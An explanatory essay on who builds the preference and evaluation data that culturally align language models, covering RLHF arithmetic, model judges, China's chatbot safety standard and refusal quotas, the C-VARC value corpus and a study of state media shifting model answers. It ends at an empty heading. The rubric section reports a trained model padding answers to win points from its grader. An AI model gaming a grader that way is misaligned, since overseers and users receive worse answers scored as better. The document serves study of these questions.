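# Who Should Build the Preference and Evaluation Data That Aligns AI Models for a Particular Culture

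## What preference data and evaluation data do, and where their builder's choices enter

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. The model can then imitate many kinds of text, but it does not reliably answer questions, refuse dangerous requests or keep to one tone. Developers teach it to do these things in later stages of training, called post-training. Much of post-training relies on preference data, in which annotators record which of several answers to the same prompt they prefer. Annotators are people, paid or unpaid, who write, compare or grade answers for a dataset. Developers then check the model with evaluation data, which consists of questions and the standards for grading answers to them.

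Preference data and evaluation data both reflect judgements about what makes an answer good, and people brought up in different places judge differently. If most annotators come from one country, or one company writes all the grading standards, the finished model may show homogenisation, where its answers narrow towards one set of values or one style, whatever the user's culture. Governments, companies and groups of speakers have responded by building data for particular cultures. This creates a risk of political steering, in which whoever controls the data shapes a model's answers to favour a government, a party or an owner. Deciding who should build the data requires some understanding of how the data affects a model and where the builder's choices affect the data.

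### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user writes that her mother can no longer live alone and asks what to do. The developer has a model write two candidate answers. One explains how to choose a care home, and the other explains how to make room for the mother in the family's house. An annotator reads both and marks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of such choices and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score predicting how much people would like it. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the version it started as. This sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many developers instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen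 and rejected answers.

The method works because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. But annotators only pick the best of the answers shown, and all of them may be wrong. An annotator whose family would consider neither a care home nor a shared house still has to pick. Developers also prefer to take the candidate answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because such data trains the model better, so annotators choose among the kinds of answers that model already writes. Some early forms let annotators record on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred an answer, but the developers reduced the rating to a win or a loss before training.

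The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for turning the results of pairwise contests into a ranking. With r(A) for the score of answer A, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the gap widens. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, sigmoid(gap) should equal 0.6, so the gap should be ln(60/40) ≈ 0.405.

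The scores still record the minority's preference, since anyone can work back from a gap of 0.405 to the 40 people who wanted B. Training the model towards high scores then reduces the minority's share. When this training includes a penalty of weight β for drifting from the starting model, the known best solution is for the model to give each answer in proportion to its starting share multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what this means for a divided population. If the starting model gave A and B equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds of A over B after training are e^(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1. The model gives A about 98% of the time. Even a split of 55 to 45 ends at 88%, and with 80 to 20 the minority's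 answer practically vanishes. The model would reproduce the 60/40 split only at a weight of 1, but developers typically set the weight between 0.01 and 0.1, and weights below 0.1 favour the majority even more than these figures show.

The calculation describes the optimum, and a real training run may stop short of it. The sharpening is also not always harmful. In the public dataset on which Slocum and colleagues trained their models, annotators disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably random error, which a majority vote filters out. They propose a method that separates the penalty's two effects, keeping the model near its starting point and keeping its answers varied, so that a developer can aim for shares closer to those in the population. The method worked best at a middle setting, because answer quality fell when they increased variety further.

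No setting can distinguish annotator error from real disagreement. A hundred wavering annotators who each choose A six times in ten produce the same gap of 0.405 as sixty who always choose A and forty who always choose B. If most of the forty belong to one religion or region, the pairs don't show it. A builder who wants to keep that difference has to record who made each choice.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it had given A only 1% of the time, the same annotators would have raised A to about 37%, and an answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero whatever anyone prefers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model favors one answer so heavily, 99 to 1, that training can discard the minority opinion altogether. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*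 (2026) applies the same term to training without any drift penalty, which leaves only the top-scoring answer. Dependence on the starting model is a serious limit for a small culture, because comparisons can amplify an answer that earlier training made possible but are a poor way to add a new one.

When there are three or more candidate answers, the builder also chooses a voting rule, usually without calling it that. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. This rule favours the answer that few people object to. Suppose 51 annotators rank A first, C second and B last, while 49 rank C first, B second and A last. A beats each rival by 51 to 49, but C wins the Borda count by 149 points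 to A's 102. If B is removed, A wins. Whoever supplies the candidate answers can therefore change a result that appears to depend only on the annotators.

### How far models and written rules replace annotators

Human comparisons are expensive. In *Lecture 7*, from a course based on the textbook, Lambert estimates that one comparison costs $1 to $10 or more from a person and less than a cent from a model. He says a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with the data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. Few language communities can afford that, and many teams with small budgets now use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers in place of a person.

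Models have replaced people more in some parts of this work than in others. They now write most of the example answers that a new model imitates at the start of post-training. Academic studies find that models also judge comparisons about as well as people do, but the leading companies still treat their human preference data as an advantage over competitors. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of the preference data for their latest models comes from people and how much from models. In January 2026, the American AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document setting out the values it wants them to have. Claude uses the document to rank possible responses, and the company can train later versions on those rankings. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, also mentions crowd workers whose tasks include preference selection.

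Outsiders can read a written rule and object to it more easily than they can a large set of individual choices. But a written rule also lets a few people at one company decide questions on which thousands of annotators might have disagreed, even if those few ask outside experts for comment, as Anthropic did.

Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while data from models has little noise but a lot of bias. Models used as judges also tend to favour their own writing. Bias is the more serious problem for cultural work, because random errors average out as a dataset grows and a consistent bias does not.

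The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model whose developers generated several answers to each prompt and had gpt-oss-120b, a model from the American company OpenAI, judge them. For most of the data, the judge gave each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 10 based on its usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The developers then paired the highest-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with the lowest-scoring, as the rejected one. To reduce a known length bias, they dropped pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other. None of the six qualities concerns what a Japanese reader would find polite or fitting, so on those points the pairs reflect whatever leanings the judge has.

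*Thomson* (2026) presents a model for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country or organisation controls itself. One part of its post-training was meant to restore skills that earlier stages had weakened. In that part, openly available models wrote candidate answers, and a judge model compared the answers in pairs and ranked them by number of wins. The developers excluded models from the judge's own family so that it would not favour their answers. This removes one bias, but the ranking still depends on the judge's general preferences.

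### How a test shapes the model it measures

Evaluation data has a question bank, a grading standard and a judge. The standard may be an answer key, a reference answer or a rubric, which lists the criteria an answer should meet. The judge may be a person, an AI model or a simple program that compares answers with the key.

An answer key is reasonable for factual questions but doubtful for questions about values. In *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) examined 105 datasets for testing how well models fit particular cultures and classed 97.1% of them as aimed only at the majority view. Many start from large opinion surveys, which record how a population divides, and keep only the most common response as the correct one. In an illustrative question from Slocum and colleagues about reducing income inequality, 55% of people choose a higher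 minimum wage and the other 45% are spread over three other policies. A test with one correct answer gives full marks to a model that always picks the minimum wage. The same model would do badly on a test that used the same survey but measured how closely the model's spread of answers matched the population's.

Tests also influence training. When a developer tries several mixtures of data and keeps the version with the best score, the test's author has in effect chosen the mixture. The influence is more direct when the grading standard serves as the reward. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of feedback for tasks where no program can check the answer, and notes that researchers now generate each from the other. So a rubric written for a test can end up as training data.

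*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a rubric-trained model with the untrained version on 100 research questions in each of three training runs. A model judge picked the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs. The same judge checked whether each answer avoided padding and repetition. Among the winning answers, those from the trained model passed that check at most 1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for those from the untrained model. Training had taught the model to add material because doing so earned points. A rubric for cultural fit could go wrong in the same way if, say, it rewarded every mention of a local custom.

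### Four things called culture

Builders who say they are aligning a model with a culture may have quite different things in mind. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, reviewed 20 tests and separated four senses of the word:

- Knowledge: facts, foods, holidays and traditions that a model can recall or get wrong.
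- Preferences: shared moral, social or political attitudes, which researchers usually take from surveys or from annotators' pooled judgements.
- Norms of interaction, which they call "dynamics": how people speak and behave with one another in a given situation.
- Bias: stereotypes about groups that show up in a model's answers.

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) sorts training data into these classes and gives examples. A British user's regret over the vote to leave the European Union counts as preference. A shy traveller's question about how to approach Americans belongs to norms of interaction. A bias test names two people at a courthouse, with no other information, and the question is which of them abstains from drugs, so any pick exposes a stereotype.

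The four senses call for different annotators. A few well-informed people can write and check questions about festivals, but they can't settle what a nation thinks about divorce, because that answer depends on who is sampled and how much weight each person gets. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that many tests let a few annotators represent a whole group and treat their disagreement as noise, even though arguing over norms is a normal part of culture.

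Sahu and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere's research lab, had a model label 5.6 million samples from public datasets for cultural content. About 65% of the pretraining text had such content, compared with 12% of the prompts for instruction training, 18% of those in a widely used preference dataset and under 1% of those for reasoning training. In two smaller datasets that multilingual crowds wrote, the share was at least 50%. These figures are uncertain because it is hard to decide what counts as cultural. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the three people who checked the labels scored between 0.24 and 0.57, depending on the language. When the team further trained a small model on only the cultural samples from a general dataset, its score on an etiquette test rose by just 0.2 points and its mathematics score fell by five. They suggest that data written for the purpose may work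 better, which is the main practical argument for building such data.

Most builders define a culture by language or nationality because both are easy to record. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, region made up 37.9% of the group labels and language 28.9%, while religion and ethnicity each made up less than 4%. But language matches culture only loosely. In the web text that Sahu and colleagues examined, 74% of the Portuguese cultural samples that named a place concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. The Arabic samples were spread across Egypt (19%), Saudi Arabia (11%), Morocco (6%) and many other countries. A model trained on "Portuguese" data would therefore lean towards Brazil, and a builder who hires "Arabic speakers" has not yet specified whose habits the model will learn.

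Nationality has the opposite fault of grouping together people who differ. Wu and colleagues give the example of a recipe service for Singapore, which could offer the typical dish or treat Malay and Indian cooking as equally Singaporean. Some tests are even cruder, and AlKhamissi and colleagues found one that put Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. They would still keep nationality as one layer among several, partly because laws differ by country.

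### Who builds the data, and the five decisions

State-curated data is data that a government writes, selects, or specifies through binding rules. Data is company-built when an AI company decides its questions, annotators and use, and community-built when speakers of the language or members of the culture decide most of its content. A state can pay for the work and compel others to use the result, but it has an interest in how the model describes it. Companies have the money and infrastructure, but their first concern is selling a product. Communities know the culture best but usually have the least money. They may also be the only people able to annotate data in a low-resource language, one with little digital text or speech for training models.

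Most projects mix the three. The Japanese developers of LLM-jp-4 chose their own prompts but used an American company's model for the scoring. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an Arabic instruction dataset that ChatGPT translated from English. Native speakers then corrected the language and adapted it to local culture. The annotators were Arab, but the topics came from an English dataset. A single label such as "community-built" would hide that, so it is more useful to ask who made each of five decisions.

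| Decision | In preference data | In evaluation data |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions | Which prompts the annotators see | Which topics the test covers |
| Who supplies the candidate answers | Which people or models write the answers to compare | Which options a question offers |
| Who annotates | Whose choices train the model | Who writes the grading standard and applies it |
| How disagreement is combined | By majority, by average, or with each group's choices kept apart | One correct answer, or a range of accepted ones |
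| Who controls the finished data | Who may train on it, alter it or sell it | Who may see the questions and publish the scores |

The last decision gets the least attention in technical papers, although it determines whether anyone can check the other four. Lambert reports that data vendors' standard terms often forbid buyers to publish the data. He adds that, as of 2026, no openly released model came with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders mostly have to infer from the answers of a company's model whose preferences it follows.

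## China's national standard and its state-backed value datasets

China's government regulates the data that shapes chatbots and funds some of it. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, lists 31 risks that an AI service must avoid, but companies write the test questions. State-backed institutes publish training text and a large collection of rules about right and wrong behaviour. The state therefore sets most of the grading standard, while companies and researchers choose the annotators and write many of the questions.

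### Why officials want Chinese data

Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology tested ChatGPT on questions in Chinese when it was new, and published their results in 2023. It called the basketball player Yao Ming the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States, and confused *Journey to the West* with *Dream of the Red Chamber*, two classic novels written two centuries apart. The researchers also complained of "biased commentary about China" and of the chatbot's failure to refuse political questions about the country. *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, an August 2026 New York Times article by Pierson and Wang, connects these complaints with China's current data policy. Most training data is in English, and officials believe it carries a Western way of thinking.

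ChatGPT has changed many times since 2023, so the particular errors are weak evidence about current models. The general worry is reasonable, because a model trained on little Chinese text will probably know less about Chinese novels. More and better Chinese text would help, but it would not resolve the complaint that a chatbot answers political questions at all, which is about who may discuss China's politics, not accuracy.

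### Thirty-one risks and the tests for them

Two government agencies issued the standard in April 2025. It mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which have to file with the authorities. The English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The risks fall into five groups:

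- Eight breaches of the "socialist core values", the Communist Party's official list of national values. They include inciting subversion of the state, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harming the national image.
- Nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region or gender.
- Five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
- Seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy.
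- Two failures that matter in specialised services such as medical information: grossly inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones.

Many governments would put most of these on their own lists. Harming the national image is different because an accurate answer can do it.

Companies have to build three banks of questions and a keyword list, which they use to filter text.

| Tool | Minimum size | Set by topic | Left to the company | Result required |
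|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions testing the content of answers | 2,000 | 1,130 | 870 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 340 | 160 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 260 | 240 | At most 5% refused |
| Keywords | 10,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | None |

Companies must update the keywords at least once a week and the questions at least once a month.

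The content test requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. A company with the smallest permitted bank, 2,000 questions, can allocate the remaining 870 as it likes. The core-values group could therefore make up anywhere from 400 questions, a fifth of the bank, to 1,270, nearly two thirds.

This freedom matters because the pass mark applies to the whole test. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and the model may give up to 100 bad answers. If core-values questions make up a fifth of the bank, the draw will include about 200 of them. A model could fail half of those and still pass if it made no other mistakes.

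The refusal tests close part of this gap. The must-refuse questions cover the same 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each. The must-not-refuse questions cover 13 subjects, nine of which concern China: its system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health. An assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. If the assessor draws 300 from each, the model may answer at most 15 of the questions it should refuse and refuse at most 15 of those it should answer.

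To pass, a model therefore has to answer ordinary questions about China's political system, and its answers must not harm the national image or undermine social stability. Together the tests favour an approved answer over both a refusal and a critical one. Models still commonly evade the most sensitive subjects. Pierson and Wang report that DeepSeek's chatbot avoided questions about China's leader, Xi Jinping, and about the "zero COVID" policy.

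Developers must also bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This is harmless for questions about chemistry, but on questions that divide the public, it means judging accuracy by agreement with the majority, so the rule itself requires more homogeneous answers.

### Training text and annotators

Before a company collects text from a source, such as a web domain or a published dataset, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content falls under any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not collect from that source. It must check again after collection. Because the limit applies to whole sources, a foreign newspaper's political coverage could prevent a company from collecting its science and sports pages too. Later preference training adds few new answers, so this early filter may affect the finished model more than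 anything annotators do.

Companies that use foreign text must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, but the standard gives no ratio. CSET notes that the Chinese word for "foreign" also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A Chinese-language novel published in Taipei therefore counts as foreign.

Companies must train annotators in the relevant laws, the annotation rules and ways of checking content. Annotators must pass a test before they start work, and companies must retest them periodically. Annotators may not review their own work. A reviewer must approve every item of data meant to make answers safer, while companies check a sample from each batch of data that teaches a model some other skill.

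These procedures should reduce careless errors. They also make annotators' judgements more alike, because people who cannot apply the official rules do not get the work. The standard sets no requirements for annotators' region, ethnicity, religion or age, so a company could comply by hiring only graduates from a single city.

The standard also suggests using the question bank to improve the model and then testing the model again. A company that trains its model on its own test questions learns less from the second score, although the monthly updates help if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

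Two companion standards, GB/T 45674 on annotation and GB/T 45652 on training data, cover these subjects in more detail. In its note on the annotation draft, CSET says the definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. China issued final versions of both standards in April 2025. Eight months later, CSET had still not found a public copy of the full text of either, according to its *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025).

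### The drafting companies and the doubts about enforcement

Many of the companies subject to the standard helped write it. The drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant, iFlytek, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI, along with universities such as Tsinghua and Peking, state research bodies and an institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list contains no consumer group, religious body or organisation for an ethnic minority.

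GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding. The appendix with the bank sizes and refusal thresholds is only "for reference", though the 90% pass mark is in the main text. Bit Wise argued in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk based on the 2024 draft, that the standard might still bind companies in practice. To offer a chatbot to the public, a company has to submit its annotation rules, keyword list and test questions to the authorities.

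CSET doubts that the state can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. Companies run the required tests themselves. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could use forbidden training data and hide it. Several Chinese lawyers also said the rules on tracing data sources are hard to enforce. In 2024, Alibaba openly asked for looser control of training data and proposed that regulators rely more on restricting what models produce.

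But the authorities also run their own tests before a service opens to the public. NetEase, a Chinese technology company, reports that provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard requires. It recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and reaching a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase sells compliance services and a NetEase company helped draft the standard, so it has some interest in making approval sound demanding. The government tests are stronger evidence that companies cannot simply invent their results.

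By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 more for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists another 72 for March and April, bringing the total to 868. If each company writes its own test questions, a score of 92% from one is not comparable to 92% from another. A common test would fix this, and it would also move the question-writing from companies to the state. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities have started building their own safety benchmark.

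Enforcement may also vary with China's confidence in its technology and economy. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a cycle in which this confidence shifts the balance between control and growth. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, and that some officials worried too much regulation would leave China behind the United States.

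### Training text from state-backed institutes

The state also supplies text directly. In 2023 a committee linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released a politically approved corpus. It contained 100 million items totaling 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words), according to The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens*. Meta had trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, 40 times as many. The corpus was too small to produce a capable model on its own, but a developer could mix it with other text.

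WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls") comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Pierson and Wang describe it as the largest Chinese dataset that developers anywhere can download for free. It covers history, law, medicine, literature, sport and current events, and its builders designed it to fit "mainstream Chinese values". It is available in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

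A few billion words of approved history might have little effect on a model's values if they were part of a much larger collection, but a good deal more if the developer used them late in training or had little other text in the language. Pierson and Wang cite no experiment that measures WanJuan's effect on a finished model.

### How researchers made the C-VARC value rules

*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to preference data, because its 257,609 short rules are judgements about behaviour, such as "Helping the underprivileged is commendable behavior". Several of the researchers work at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institute that also helped draft the national standard.

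They started from the 12 socialist core values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. They divided these into 50 narrower values using published work and expert consultation. The short definitions settle some questions in advance. Freedom, for example, means individual choice "within the legal framework".

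Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, filtered two English-language collections of moral rules and kept 71,411 that fitted the framework. It also wrote rules based on scenarios from Chinese websites, the Party newspaper *People's Daily* and other datasets, and 190,678 of these remained after filtering. So 27% of the initial corpus of Chinese values consisted of existing rules written in English, mostly about Western settings.

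Forty annotators with backgrounds in AI or philosophy then reviewed 36,000 rules, with two people checking each rule and a third settling disagreements. They removed 1,980 rules as unrelated to values and rewrote 1,426. The first two reviewers agreed closely, with an agreement score above 0.85 out of 1. But each annotator checked 1,800 rules in about three hours, or one every six seconds. The researchers say most rules needed only a quick confirmation. Annotators could spot an incomplete sentence in that time, but they could hardly consider whether people in different parts of China would accept a moral claim.

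Qwen2.5-72B reviewed the remaining 226,089 rules, guided by human-reviewed examples. The published totals imply that it rewrote about 17% of these rules and removed fewer than 0.5%, while the human reviewers rewrote 4% of theirs and removed 5.5%. The human sample was not a simple random one, so the rates need not match exactly, but gaps this large suggest that the model applied the instructions differently. Many of its rewrites may have corrected only the wording. The researchers do not report how many changed a rule's moral position.

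Wu, Shen and colleagues also used the rules to train two small models. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write 5,000 user questions, each based on one of the 50 values and a matching rule. They then had it answer each question in a separate step, without giving it the value or the rule. For comparison, they made a second set of 5,000 with questions based on the value alone.

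On CMoralEval, a Chinese test of moral judgement, training with the rule-based questions raised Qwen3-8B from 81.5% to 86.1% and Llama-3.1-8B from 62.9% to 66.0%. Training with the value-only questions raised Qwen to 83.1% but lowered Llama to 53.1%. Most of the 12.8-point gap between the two methods on Llama therefore comes from the value-only training lowering its score. The rules influenced only the questions, while DeepSeek's model supplied every answer, so the small models learned that model's judgements about what to do.

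The researchers also used the corpus to create dilemmas in which neither choice counts as correct. They searched for pairs of conflicting rules and had Qwen2.5-72B write 404,505 dilemmas in which following one rule means breaking the other. They then gave 17 models a sample of 10,998 dilemmas. The models did not all make the same choice in 65% of these, but that figure includes dilemmas where only one model differed from the rest. Some of the conflicts are also doubtful, since the automatic search rated "Respect everyone" and "You should respect dogs" as almost certainly contradictory.

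In one dilemma, a government had to choose between putting its own citizens first and treating people of all nationalities equally. The models' answers did not divide by the developer's country. Alibaba's Qwen models and ByteDance's Doubao models put citizens first, as did Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek's models chose equal treatment, as did models from Anthropic and Google.

### What agreement among five annotators can establish

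To check whether the rules match Chinese opinion, Wu, Shen and colleagues recruited five more people with Chinese cultural backgrounds who had not worked on the corpus. Each read 170 scenarios and picked one of three responses: one based on a C-VARC rule, one based on a contrasting rule from the English-language collections, and one distractor. The instructions were to choose "from your perspective" and did not identify where the options came from. The five picked the C-VARC option between 87.5% and 98.2% of the time.

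These scores are high largely because the alternatives were easy to reject. One pair set "Do not sell drugs" against "It's fine to sell drugs", and another set a rule against discriminating by skin colour against advice to avoid people with very dark skin. Most people in most countries would choose the C-VARC side of both, so agreement on them is not evidence that a rule is distinctively Chinese. Questions about gun ownership come closer to testing a real cultural difference, and the five chose the C-VARC option on those 98% of the time.

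Politics produced more disagreement. All ten political rule pairs concerned communism, with C-VARC rules such as "Supporting communism is good". Annotators chose the C-VARC option 86% of the time on average, but one chose it in only 68% of the 50 scenarios. The models varied far more, with the three Chinese models choosing it 80% to 86% of the time and the four American models 25% to 47%. The researchers now interpret the political results separately and do not use them as evidence of the corpus's overall cultural fit.

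Five people are also far too few to represent a country. If one Chinese adult in five rejected a rule, five adults drawn at random would still all accept it 33% of the time (0.8 to the power 5). These five were not drawn at random but answered online advertisements. People in China may also be cautious about rejecting communism in a study run by a state institute, even when asked for their personal view. The test can show that a handful of people did not find the rules strange, but not how many citizens share them.

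The 40 reviewers were instructed to judge whether a rule violated "the Chinese value system", so their agreement score measures how consistently they applied an official framework. It doesn't show whether they shared those values, because a reviewer could disagree with every rule in the corpus and still mark each one correctly.

### Citizens who disagree with the official values

The instructions for those reviewers include an example in which the original rule approves of proposing ideas about paying surrogate mothers. The reviewer marks it as a violation and replaces it with "Surrogacy is illegal and seriously violates ethical principles". A majority vote would have recorded that some people held the first view and were outvoted. Rewriting turns the minority's statement into another statement of the official position, so anyone who trains on the finished corpus sees only that position.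 Human reviewers found only 204 violations among 36,000 rules, but Qwen2.5-72B had already filtered the material for fit with the framework.

Defining values by law has a serious defence. Laws bind citizens who dislike them, and any government may require companies to obey its laws. Some of the standard's rules, such as the ban on discrimination by ethnicity or belief, protect people whom a majority might mistreat. Wu, Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that C-VARC covers one framework and does not represent every value or individual preference in Chinese society.

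The defence supports the claim that a chatbot in China should obey Chinese law, but not the claim that it reflects what Chinese people value. That second claim would need evidence about the people, including those who disagree. The standard requires no such evidence, and C-VARC has the answers of five annotators. Public debate is unlikely to supply the missing evidence because, as Pierson and Wang note, censorship and the volume of official media often drown out independent Chinese voices.

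### The 2026 data plan and the offer to other countries

China now also wants developers abroad to use its data. Early in 2026, its National Data Administration published a plan to make the country a data powerhouse by the end of 2028. Pierson and Wang report that the plan proposes high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields, including scientific research, manufacturing and autonomous vehicles, and calls for sharing datasets worldwide. In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China pledged to share data with dozens of developing countries to help them build their own AI systems.

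Much of the plan addresses a shortage of useful data within China. Chinese companies and government departments keep their data in separate stores, and AI developers struggle to find enough. This is one reason they rely on distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, often American. A Chinese model can therefore pass the national tests and still have learned many of its behaviours from an American company's model. The plan would open the separate stores and replace cheap manual labelling with work by experts. It also encourages universities to teach annotation and recent graduates to make it a career.

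A country with little money and little digital text could benefit from free data in Arabic, Thai or Vietnamese. But Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warns that such exports give authoritarian states more power to dictate a chatbot's values. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects the exports to tie users to Chinese technology. These are predictions, though a study in *Nature* has linked Chinese state media to the answers that American models give in Chinese.

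The risk probably differs by field, since history and current events leave far more room for political steering than factory measurements or driving records. A recipient also has more control over open files than over a company's private preference data, because the recipient's experts can search the text, remove parts and add local sources. Those experts will find it much harder to detect what the Chinese builders left out, especially in subjects where they have no other collection for comparison.

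## How state-controlled media changes the answers of foreign models

China's testing standard covers chatbots that serve the public in China, so a foreign developer who stays out of that market can ignore it. Press control is harder to avoid because American companies train their models on text from the whole web, and some of the Chinese text there repeats what the government wrote. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of whether such text affects the models' answers. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

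### State wording in Chinese web text

The researchers used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to scripts from the central government. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They compared both with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, and counted a web page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. They judged that in at least 85.6% of the pairs just above the cut-off, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

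About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, matched text from state media. That is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because other sites copy Wikipedia too. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, state media still had 12 times as many matches.

The share is higher among pages with political keywords, such as the names of leaders and institutions, where it ranges from 3.28% to 23.98%. Pages about soccer and the weather stay close to the average. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that government text makes up only a small fraction of Chinese training data. That is true of the whole collection, but a model's answer about a Chinese leader probably depends more on the pages that mention him.

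Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. Most of the others contained passages of state wording rather than whole articles. A developer who blocked those sites would therefore miss most of the matching pages.

### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state media and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The opening words of the state phrases had a wider range of continuations in CulturaX, so the phrases were not simply easier to guess.

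A model that can finish such a phrase has probably seen it in training, but the test cannot show whether the phrase affects its answers to political questions.

### What further training did to Llama 2

To measure that effect, the researchers needed a model whose training they could change. They chose Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with openly available weights and very little Chinese in its original training data. They made three versions by training it further on different Chinese text:

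- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar in topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX without state wording

They then trained every version and the original model to answer questions, using 6,706 instructions, mostly in English. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with the original's and picked the one more favourable to China. If the extra text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the new version's answer about half the time.

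After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. So part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general, and the scripts add to it.

The differences were large enough to reverse some answers. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 examples of scripted news called China "a democratic country". The version trained on unscripted news also answered no, but described China's political system as a hybrid.

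The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. It was weaker in English.

This experiment supports a causal claim about Llama 2 because the researchers changed the training text and measured the result. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, which are trained on state media mixed with far more text of other kinds. Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text, and the news was added late in its training, when new material tends to have more influence. The researchers accept that the experiment only demonstrates a plausible mechanism, though they obtained similar results with Llama 3.1 8B.

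### The same question in Chinese and in English

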